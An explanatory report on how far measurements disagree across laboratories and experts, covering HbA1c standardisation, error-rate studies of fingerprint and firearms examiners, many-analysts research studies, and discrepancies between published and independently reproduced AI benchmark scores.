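The DCCT gave doctors a reason to care about HbA1c results and gave the NGSP a scale that nobody had an incentive to renegotiate. The NGSP also had relatively few parties to persuade, because once a manufacturer corrects its calibration, results improve at every laboratory that uses the method, with no action by the laboratories. The College's main HbA1c survey has more than 2,500 laboratories, but a survey that English and Lenters-Westra cite covered only 26 methods.

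Mistakes spread in the same way. A method used in the United Kingdom recently began giving results that were too high, and healthy people were diagnosed with diabetes before anyone corrected the error.

Until January 2025, the US government did not set the grading rules for HbA1c, so the College could put pressure on laboratories and, through them, on manufacturers. The government had proposed a limit of 10 per cent, and almost all of the 107 comments it received were objections. It settled on 8 per cent because it worried that a tighter limit would reduce access to testing. The College now grades by the federal limit but still requires the laboratories it accredits to meet 6 per cent in its main survey (NGSP, 2026).

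Progress has slowed. The target is a spread of 2.5 per cent or less, and in the 2025 survey 60 per cent of laboratories used a method that met it at all five concentrations tested. David Sacks, who chairs the NGSP's steering committee, has suggested that laboratories may not be able to agree much more closely.

### Soluble transferrin receptor

Cells that are short of iron display more transferrin receptor, a protein that partly ends up in the blood. Doctors can measure this soluble form to detect iron deficiency, but different manufacturers' tests still give different results for the same patient. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* (Lyle, Budd et al., 2023) investigated whether the World Health Organization's reference material for the soluble receptor and pools of human serum behave like patient samples, and whether using them would reduce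 the variation between tests.

A commutable material makes agreement possible but does not guarantee it. Soluble transferrin receptor has had no equivalent of the DCCT to link one method's results to patients' health, so doctors rely on the normal range that each manufacturer supplies. A manufacturer that switched to a common scale would have to revise its range and explain to customers why their patients' results had suddenly changed, and it would gain little unless its competitors switched too.

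Many hormones and antibodies circulate in several molecular forms, and different tests respond to different mixtures of them. Chemists can't make a pure reference material until they agree on which form, or which mixture, the test should measure.

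## How far do experts disagree when given the same evidence?

A manufacturer can recalibrate a cholesterol method for every laboratory that uses it. But a fingerprint examiner who compares a smudged crime-scene print with a suspect's relies mainly on trained judgement, so the examiner is the measuring instrument. Researchers can still measure how often examiners are right, how often an examiner gives the same answer twice about the same prints (repeatability) and how often two examiners agree (reproducibility).

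### Fingerprints

In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners pairs of samples whose true origin only the researchers know, then record the answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's scientific advisers (PCAST), explains that such studies are necessary because nobody can inspect the procedure inside an examiner's head and real cases rarely reveal the right answer. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, assuming that the one known mistake among its 11 million identifications was the only one.

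PCAST's model example is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. To make the task hard, the researchers took the non-matching prints from searches of an FBI database of 58 million people, which return the most similar prints.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that examiners declared a match between prints from different people in 0.1 per cent of comparisons (false positives) and wrongly ruled out the true source in 7.5 per cent (false negatives). Five examiners made the six false positives, each on a different pair of prints, so no two examiners made the same one. In contrast, 85 per cent of examiners made at least one false negative.

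About seven months later, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 of their old pairs again, without being told that they had seen the prints before. On matching pairs, they repeated 89 per cent of their identifications. Of the 29 they changed, 20 became "no conclusion" and nine became exclusions. On non-matching pairs, they repeated 91 per cent of their exclusions but only 73 per cent of their "no conclusion" answers. These figures leave out pairs that the examiner had got wrong the first time, which the researchers retested separately. In those retests, the examiners repeated none of the four false positives and 68 of the 226 false negatives.

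When fingerprint examiners judged the same prints again, most of the answers they changed were borderline cases. They repeated 92 per cent of the identifications they had rated easy or of medium difficulty, but 69 per cent of those they had rated difficult. The chance that another examiner would make the same identification was 85 per cent for the easier group and 55 per cent for the difficult one. On non-matching pairs, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70 per cent as often as they disagreed with each other. Much of the disagreement between examiners therefore resembles the variation in one examiner's repeated judgements more than a stable bias.

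The 72 fingerprint examiners had a false negative rate of 8.8 per cent in the first test. Ulery and colleagues estimate that 2.7 per cent of matching pairs would still end in a false exclusion if the same examiner repeated the comparison months later, and 1.7 per cent if a different examiner did it without knowing the first answer. A different examiner catches more of these errors because a few people make a disproportionate share of them.

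### Bullets and cartridge cases

A gun leaves fine marks on the bullet and cartridge case, and firearms examiners compare these marks under a microscope to decide whether two items came from the same gun. The FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, tested examiners on 20,130 such comparisons. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) reports that 8,640 comparisons measured accuracy, 5,700 repeatability and 5,790 reproducibility.

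*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes the accuracy part of a study, for which 173 examiners volunteered. In each comparison, they compared one questioned item with two known items fired from a single gun. About a third of the sets were matches. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that tend to mark poorly, so the comparisons were probably harder than most casework. Examiners could answer "identification", "elimination", "unsuitable" or one of three grades of "inconclusive" (leaning towards a match, against it or neither way).

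The estimated false positive rate was 0.66 per cent for bullets and 0.93 per cent for cartridge cases, and the false negative rates were 2.87 and 1.87 per cent respectively. Errors were concentrated among a few examiners. Six made 33 of the 112 errors across both kinds of item, while about 80 per cent of examiners made no errors on bullets.

Agreement was much weaker than these rates suggest. The organisers measured it by sending sets out again, either to the same examiner or to a different one, without saying that the sets were being reused. *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) covers this part of the study. Dorfman and Valliant had already criticised it, based on an earlier report, in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022). The table uses their figures to show the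 share of bullet comparisons in which two answers agreed.

| Bullet sets | Same examiner twice | Two different examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, all six answers separate | 79.0% | 67.8% |
| Matching, inconclusives merged | 83.4% | 72.4% |
| Non-matching, all six answers separate | 64.7% | 30.9% |
| Non-matching, inconclusives merged | 83.6% | 54.6% |

The earlier report judged these results satisfactory because most examiners agreed more often than they would by chance. Chance agreement is how often two examiners would give the same answer if their answers were unrelated. If two examiners each say "elimination" a third of the time, they will both say it about a ninth of the time by chance. The same calculation applies to each of the other answers.

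Dorfman and Valliant object that beating chance is a very low standard when someone's liberty depends on the answer. In the accuracy part of the study, examiners did only slightly better than chance on non-matching bullets. They agreed 31 per cent of the time, while two people picking among the six answers at random, with the same frequencies as the examiners, would agree about 27 per cent of the time. With the inconclusive answers merged, examiners agreed 55 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent by chance. So whether a non-matching set of bullets gets an "elimination" or an "inconclusive" seems to depend almost entirely on who examines it.

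The examiners could still tell matching bullets from non-matching ones. They declared a match for 77 per cent of the matching sets and 0.7 per cent of the non-matching ones. They differ mainly in how much evidence they need before they rule a gun out, and unlike the fingerprint examiners, each was fairly consistent about this. When the inconclusive categories are merged, they disagreed with themselves on 16 per cent of non-matching sets and with each other on 45 per cent, which looks more like laboratories with different biases. Some laboratories forbid eliminations based on fine marks alone, but only 7 per cent of the examiners worked under such a policy.

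Reusing the same sets matters when comparing examiners, because two bullets from one gun can carry very different marks. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a committee member who bought two copies of a commercial proficiency test, with bullets from the same guns. The marks were clear enough for a definite answer in only one copy. If two examiners had each taken a different copy and disagreed, nobody could have told whether the examiners or the bullets were responsible.

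### Counting the inconclusives

Examiners called 1,861 of the 2,842 non-matching bullet sets inconclusive, so the error rate depends mostly on how the analyst counts those answers. The table uses the counts from Monson and colleagues and leaves out "unsuitable" and unrecorded answers.

| | Wrong | Inconclusive | Right | Error rate, inconclusive counted as correct | Inconclusive left out | Inconclusive counted as wrong |
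|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, non-matching | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Bullets, matching | 41 | 288 | 1,076 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases, non-matching | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Cartridge cases, matching | 25 | 339 | 1,056 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Monson and colleagues do not count an inconclusive result as an error, because an examiner who gives one makes no claim about whether the items match. This is a reasonable description of the examiner's conduct, since some bullets are too damaged or poorly marked to support any conclusion, and guessing would be worse. But it lets an examiner lower the measured error rate by calling the hard sets inconclusive.

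PCAST recommends leaving out inconclusive results when reporting a false positive rate to a jury, since the evidence against a defendant is normally a definite answer. In its extreme example, a method produces 990 inconclusives and ten false positives in 1,000 tests. Dividing by all the tests gives an error rate of 1 per cent, although every definite answer was wrong.

Some critics count an inconclusive result as an error of the whole process when the true answer is known, though not as the examiner's mistake. The resulting error rate of 66 per cent is how often the process failed to rule out a gun that had not fired the bullet, which matters to that gun's innocent owner. A jury would be badly misled if it took this figure as an estimate of how often identifications are wrong.

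A juror who hears that two bullets match also needs to know what share of identifications are false. In the study, 20 of 1,096 identifications were false, or 1.8 per cent, and a third of the sets were matches. If only a tenth of the sets had been matches and examiners had behaved the same way, the share would have been about 7.6 per cent.

Examiners called 65 per cent of the non-matching bullet sets inconclusive and 20 per cent of the matching ones, so an inconclusive result is evidence against a match. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, found the same pattern for cartridge cases. A prosecutor who presents an inconclusive result as neutral therefore understates evidence that favours the defence.

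Another idea is to ask a panel of experts whether the marks justified a definite answer, and to fault only the examiners who disagree with the panel. But the panel, like any consensus, can be wrong. In a palm print study that Monson and colleagues cite, there were 45 cases in which one examiner declared a match and the consensus was an exclusion. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

### PCAST's standard and the replies

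PCAST considers a judgement-based method valid only if black-box studies have measured its error rates on samples like those in real cases. It says the researchers should fix their analysis in advance and have no stake in the outcome, and that several separate groups should reach similar results. It also says witnesses should report the upper 95 per cent confidence limit of the false positive rate. That limit is 3 per cent after 100 independent tests with no errors, and 26 per cent after ten.

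Fingerprint comparison met this standard, but bitemark analysis had no supporting studies. Firearms examination fell short because PCAST found only one well-designed study. Many others used a closed set, in which every questioned bullet has a match somewhere in the packet, so an examiner can find the last match by elimination. In an addendum responding to critics, PCAST (2017) said that closed-set studies had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusives more than a hundredfold.

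Several forensic organisations replied to PCAST that training, experience and professional standards could also establish that a method works. PCAST answered that none of these measures how often examiners are right, and that no respondent had named another way to find out. The Justice Department had complained that PCAST ignored numerous suitable studies, but when PCAST asked for them, the department said it had none to add. Fingerprint specialists raised a better objection, that a rush of black-box studies could use up money needed to replace examiners' judgement with measurement. PCAST agreed for fingerprints, where the error rates were already known.

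The FBI and Ames study was a second large open-set test of firearms examination. With inconclusives left out, as PCAST recommends, the upper limit on the false positive rate for bullets is about 3 per cent, or more if one allows for errors clustering in a few examiners. It is less clear that the study meets PCAST's requirement of independence. The earlier well-designed study also came from the Ames Laboratory, and FBI employees wrote the new accuracy paper, although FBI examiners did not take part in the study.

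Its participants were also volunteers. Of about 250 who signed up, 173 returned their first packet and 105 stayed long enough to contribute to the repeatability results. PCAST warns that better examiners are more likely to volunteer. Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has evidence for this, and that the examiners who withdrew did not have a significantly different error rate from those who stayed. But with so few errors, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and it could not include examiners who never returned a packet.

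Missing answers cause a similar problem within a packet. If an examiner skips the hardest sets, the error rate is based on the easier ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* proposes modelling the missing answers.

The examiners also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Monson and colleagues argue that any extra care would be offset by the lower stakes of an experiment and the lack of the second reviews that laboratories use in real cases, but they did not measure these effects. Blood-lead laboratories did much worse on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. However, a fully blind study would have been very hard to run with volunteers, because US rules require informed consent.

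Newer work addresses the objection that clean test bullets differ from those found at crime scenes. NIST (2025) describes a study that focused particularly on damaged bullets and pairs of different bullet types, in which 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons.

### Many analysts, one data set

Researchers also use judgement when they analyse data, for example in deciding which records to drop and which model to fit. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of professional footballers and referees and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin.

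The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means twice the odds of a red card. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The highest estimate had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so the full range exaggerates how far apart most teams were. But confidence intervals usually account for chance in which matches are in the data, and that chance can't explain the teams' disagreement because they all had the same matches.

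In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues sent brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions to 70 teams. Each team judged whether the scans supported nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams used the same procedure. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent. Teams disagreed least on the hypotheses that nearly all of them rejected. For five of the nine, 21 to 37 per cent of teams reported a significant result.

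Some teams reached opposite conclusions even though their maps of brain activity before the final test were very similar. Similarly, a small difference in the evidence or the threshold can change a fingerprint examiner's answer on a borderline print.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, gave 73 teams the same data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 models. About a quarter of the results were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest could not be distinguished from zero. Breznau and colleagues coded the decisions each team made, but these decisions explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the results.

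Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) replied that the estimated effects were nearly all very small. On this reading, the teams agreed that immigration had little effect, and counting significant results made them look more divided than they were. The reply seems right about the size of the effect, but it does not help someone who reads only one of the papers and finds a significant result in one direction.

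These studies each used one or two questions, which the organisers might have chosen because they were contentious. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, instead sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine a claim from each. Conclusions seem to have been more robust than effect sizes. Only 34 per cent of the new analyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74 per cent reached the same conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect.

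### Different questions or poor models?

A spread in teams' results is evidence of disagreement only if the teams were trying to estimate the same quantity. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue that the teams analysing the football data were not. The question "Are referees more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin?" could refer to the raw difference in red cards between darker- and lighter-skinned players, or to the difference between players who behave identically on the pitch. These quantities need different models, just as total lead and extractable lead need different chemistry. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed one precise question and reanalysed the data, the results varied only within a narrow range. However, they decided for themselves which models were defensible, and independent teams might have made more varied choices even with a precise question.

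In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) asked 146 teams to estimate how a US programme for immigrants who had arrived as children affected full-time work. Each team did the task three times, with fewer choices left to it each time.

| Round | What the organisers fixed | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little | 3.1 percentage points |
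| 2 | The research design | 4.0 percentage points |
| 3 | The research design and the cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points |

Giving the teams a fixed design did not bring their results closer together, partly because some teams did not follow it properly. Giving them cleaned data helped more, but the spread in the last round was still about three quarters of the spread in the first. The teams therefore did not disagree only because they were answering different questions.

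Poor analysis is another possible cause of disagreement. If it were the main one, the teams that other experts rated highest should have agreed more closely. Silberzahn and colleagues had the teams rate each other's methods and found that the ratings did not explain the differences in results. Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) also found no strong relationship between ratings and agreement among 174 teams that analysed data on blue tits or eucalyptus seedlings. However, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, found that better-rated analyses varied less among 164 teams that tested hypotheses about financial markets. The spread also narrowed after the teams received feedback from reviewers.

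Quality therefore explains some of the spread in some fields. The ratings are weak evidence either way, since reviewers often disagree about what a good analysis is. Black-box studies of firearms examiners avoid this problem because the researchers know which gun fired each bullet. Nobody knows the true effect of skin colour on red cards, so a many-analysts study can show that teams disagree but not which team is closest. Such studies also do not usually ask a team to repeat its analysis from scratch months later, so they cannot separate a team's stable preferences from choices the same people might have made differently on another day.

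### One protocol, many samples

Multi-site replications reverse this design. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Each experiment used about half of the 125 samples. All sites running an experiment followed the same protocol, which experts had reviewed beforehand, but recruited their own participants. This is close to a collaborative study of a chemical method, except that the participants differ from site to site, while the chemists' samples are meant to be identical.

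Fifteen of the 28 experiments gave a significant effect in the original direction. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Apart from chance differences between small samples, the sites agreed fairly well. The between-site standard deviation, which corresponds to s_L for laboratories, was above 0.20 for only one experiment and around 0.10 for eight others. Differences between populations are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failed replications, because the effects were close to zero at nearly every site.

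The spread was small partly because the sites did not choose their own materials, exclusion rules or statistical tests, the choices that divided the analysts. A flaw in the shared protocol would have affected every site, so agreement between sites cannot refute a psychologist who blames the protocol for a failed replication. Testing that objection would require several teams to each design their own experiment for the same hypothesis.

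## How far do published AI benchmark scores differ between evaluators?

The psychology sites in *Many Labs 2* all followed one protocol, and their results agreed fairly well. AI evaluators rarely share a protocol, but their scores can also agree closely on a simple test. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with scores from its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

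| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard uncertainty | Gap / uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
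| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The uncertainty is that of Epoch AI's own score. No ratio is close to ±1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, so Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. Mistral had published no GPQA result, so the last row uses a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed and is not a test of a developer's own score.

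### Closer than chance allows

The scores agree better than the uncertainties predict. The squares of the eight ratios add up to 3.0. If the ratios were independent, the expected sum would be about 8, and a sum this low would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. This calculation leaves out any random error in the published scores. If that error were independent and as large as Epoch AI's, the expected sum would be 16, and a sum this low would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

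A likely reason is that both sides asked the same 198 questions. For DeepSeek R1, the uncertainty of 3.2 points is what a single pass through 198 questions would give, although *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis that draws on Epoch AI's data, gives 16 passes per model. So most of the uncertainty seems to concern how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, which matters for judging how good it is at science. But if these 198 questions happen to suit a model, both of its scores rise and the effect cancels in the subtraction, like a bias that two laboratories share. The gap between the scores then depends mainly on randomness in the model's answers, and the uncertainties in the table are too wide for judging it.

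Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points, or about two questions. Given how much the seven gaps vary, an average this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in 40. Developers may choose slightly better settings, or Epoch AI's runs may lose a few answers to technical faults, but seven models are too few to tell.

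Some of the agreement may also come from the way evaluators work. According to Epoch AI, people who test open models experiment at length to replicate known scores. This can cause expectation bias, because an evaluator whose result already matches has little reason to look for faults.

### Two models called o3

In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that its new model o3 had solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished maths problems. On 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), Epoch AI reported that the version OpenAI had by then released solved about 10 per cent.

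The question sets differed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that one version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and a later one had 290. If the two sets were equally hard, random selection of questions would give the scores standard uncertainties of about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The 15-point gap is about four times their combined uncertainty, so random selection does not explain it.

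Computing power probably explains more of the difference. OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the December preview of o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, under a compute limit and 88 per cent without one.

The model had changed as well. BusinessGhana quotes ARC Prize as saying that the public o3 is a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version uses less computing power than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse on ARC Prize's tests. Both FrontierMath scores could therefore be correct, each for its own version of o3, but a customer who remembered the 25 per cent score would have expected too much from the released model.

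Epoch AI had ties to OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and, according to Our World in Data, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and that many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know about it. Access to the problems could have raised OpenAI's scores but would not explain why Epoch AI's figure was lower.

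Published scores can change within a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the score for Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, fell from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then rose to 83. These percentages fit 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so differences of four problems and then two would explain the changes. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. That is plausible for a test this small, but the announcement gave no error margin.

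### DeepSeek V4 Pro

An open-weight model avoids the trouble with o3 because the developer publishes the model's files and anyone can run them. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated one such model, V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on its own servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To rule out errors in its set-up, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, finding a score of 90 per cent against the 90.1 per cent reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

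CAISI and DeepSeek still disagreed about how good the model was. CAISI judged that DeepSeek's published data put V4 Pro level with the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's own tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates a lag of 3 to 6 months, a more modest claim than CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
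|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Maths | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |

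V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and on FrontierScience, and is 14 to 17 points behind it on the last three rows. To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a model from school testing. Each AI model has an ability, θ, each question has a difficulty, δ, and

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the answers. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four.

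PortBench, which CAISI has never published, tests how well a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles are "semi-private", meaning only a few outsiders may have seen them. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen, so scores would be expected to drop on such tests if published questions had leaked into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

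Leaked questions cannot fully explain the gap, because V4 Pro trails by almost as much on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses public hacking challenges. The model may be worse at hacking than at maths, and DeepSeek's report did not feature the tests on which it does badly.

### The critics' case

Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the three bad results produce most of the gap and that each is open to question. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged the scores over tasks instead of using the official method. Brand and Lambert also consider the evaluators' simple harnesses unfair to models trained to work in more elaborate ones. An Epoch AI index that uses similar statistics puts the gap between open and closed models at 3 to 7 months.

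The weighting supports part of their objection. CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight, however many benchmarks it contained. The hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth and PortBench for a tenth, so the three disputed results, out of nine in the table, carry half the weight. The three maths tests, on which V4 Pro does well, together count for a fifth.

The complaint about ARC-AGI-2 is weaker. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* compared CAISI's scores with the official ones. Opus 4.6 scored 63 per cent in CAISI's evaluation and about 69 per cent officially, while GPT-5.5 scored 79 and 85 per cent. If the difference in method also lowered V4 Pro's score by about six points, the gap between it and the American models would be the same under either method.

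The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that another index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese models where CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which prevents it from dropping tests after seeing the results but not from choosing subjects that suit one country's models. Brand and Lambert also disagree with each other, as Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

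Reproducing the GPQA score shows that CAISI was running the model properly on short questions. A multiple-choice test would not reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks with many tool calls, such as those in PortBench.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI reproduced the developer's results on GPQA-Diamond and the maths test AIME 2026, but rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

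GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On PortBench they scored 41.7 and 60.7, a gap of about three standard uncertainties. But GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, so the case for leaked questions is no stronger here than for DeepSeek. Z.ai's claim was also about coding at a similar token consumption, whereas CAISI's covered all its subjects together. For hacking alone, which Z.ai had not reported on, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which is only four months older.

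### Causes, by size

The table lists measured effects and others calculated with simple arithmetic, from largest to smallest. The order is rough because the effects come from different models and tests.

| Cause | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, 15 hosts | about 40 points |
| Interface used to reach the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points |
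| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
| Wording of the prompt | GLM-5.2 on maths tests | 5–10% |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking test | 6 points |
| Serving software and its default settings | average over several models and tests | 4 points (standard deviation) |
| Dropped tasks | 23 of 500 missing from SWE-bench Verified | about 3 points |

Many evaluators do not run open models themselves but send questions through an API to a company that hosts the model. Epoch AI ran the GPQA-Diamond benchmark on the same models through different hosts. For GLM-4.6, an older model from Z.ai, the scores ranged from about 80 per cent to below 40, according to figures read from a chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and others returned empty answers or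 cut long ones off before the advertised limit.

The 40 points overstate the effect on published scores, because Epoch AI retried a failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong. For its public results, it normally waits until the errors are gone. A careful evaluator would notice a host that returns blank answers, but subtler differences are harder to catch. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same model differ in how much text they let it take in at once.

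The software that runs the model also changes the score. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) ran the same models on the same benchmarks with different serving software. The software alone produced a variance of 0.00074, which is a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the scores run from 0 to 1. Adding the randomness in the model's answers raised the standard deviation to 3.3 points, and leaving each program on its default settings raised it to 4.4. The differing defaults contributed about two fifths of the total variance, and an evaluator can easily avoid them by fixing the settings in advance.

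Scores also vary with settings that evaluators choose deliberately. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for maths and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Forlini reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent because OpenAI had switched to a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

Evaluators also leave out some tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3, and CAISI's version has 489. A model that solves 70 per cent of 477 problems would score between 66.8 and 71.4 per cent on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

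Some answers need a grader, often another AI model. In *OPOR-Bench* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o graded the same reports and gave average scores of 4.02 and 3.62, respectively. Neither favoured its own work by more than 0.03, so checking only for such favouritism would have missed the larger difference in strictness.

Nobody has a good figure for contamination, because evaluators seldom know what was in the training data. Occasionally they find that a model had access to the answers. The Decoder describes a small model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the test environment contained each project's later history, including the fixes the model was supposed to write. The table also omits the choice of benchmarks, because that affects the overall verdict. For V4 Pro, the verdict was either two months or eight, depending on which benchmarks were used.

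### What the published record leaves out

Readers need to know how each evaluator ran a test to tell which of these causes explains the difference between two scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and looked for the few settings needed to rerun each test, such as the randomness setting and the maximum length of an answer. At least one was missing in 96.5 per cent of cases. For tests in which a model works through a task with tools, every record lacked the plan and the limits of the evaluation.

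For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6 per cent of them on average. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the collection did not cover, so the real gap could be smaller.

Comparisons are also rare, because 98.2 per cent of the combinations had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases. This is the closest thing to an interlaboratory comparison in the public record, but Reuel and colleagues used the same threshold for every test and made no allowance for chance. A difference of two correct answers on the 30 questions of OTIS-AIME-2025 is enough to exceed it. The 181 cases are also not a random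 sample, because popular models and benchmarks attract more evaluators.

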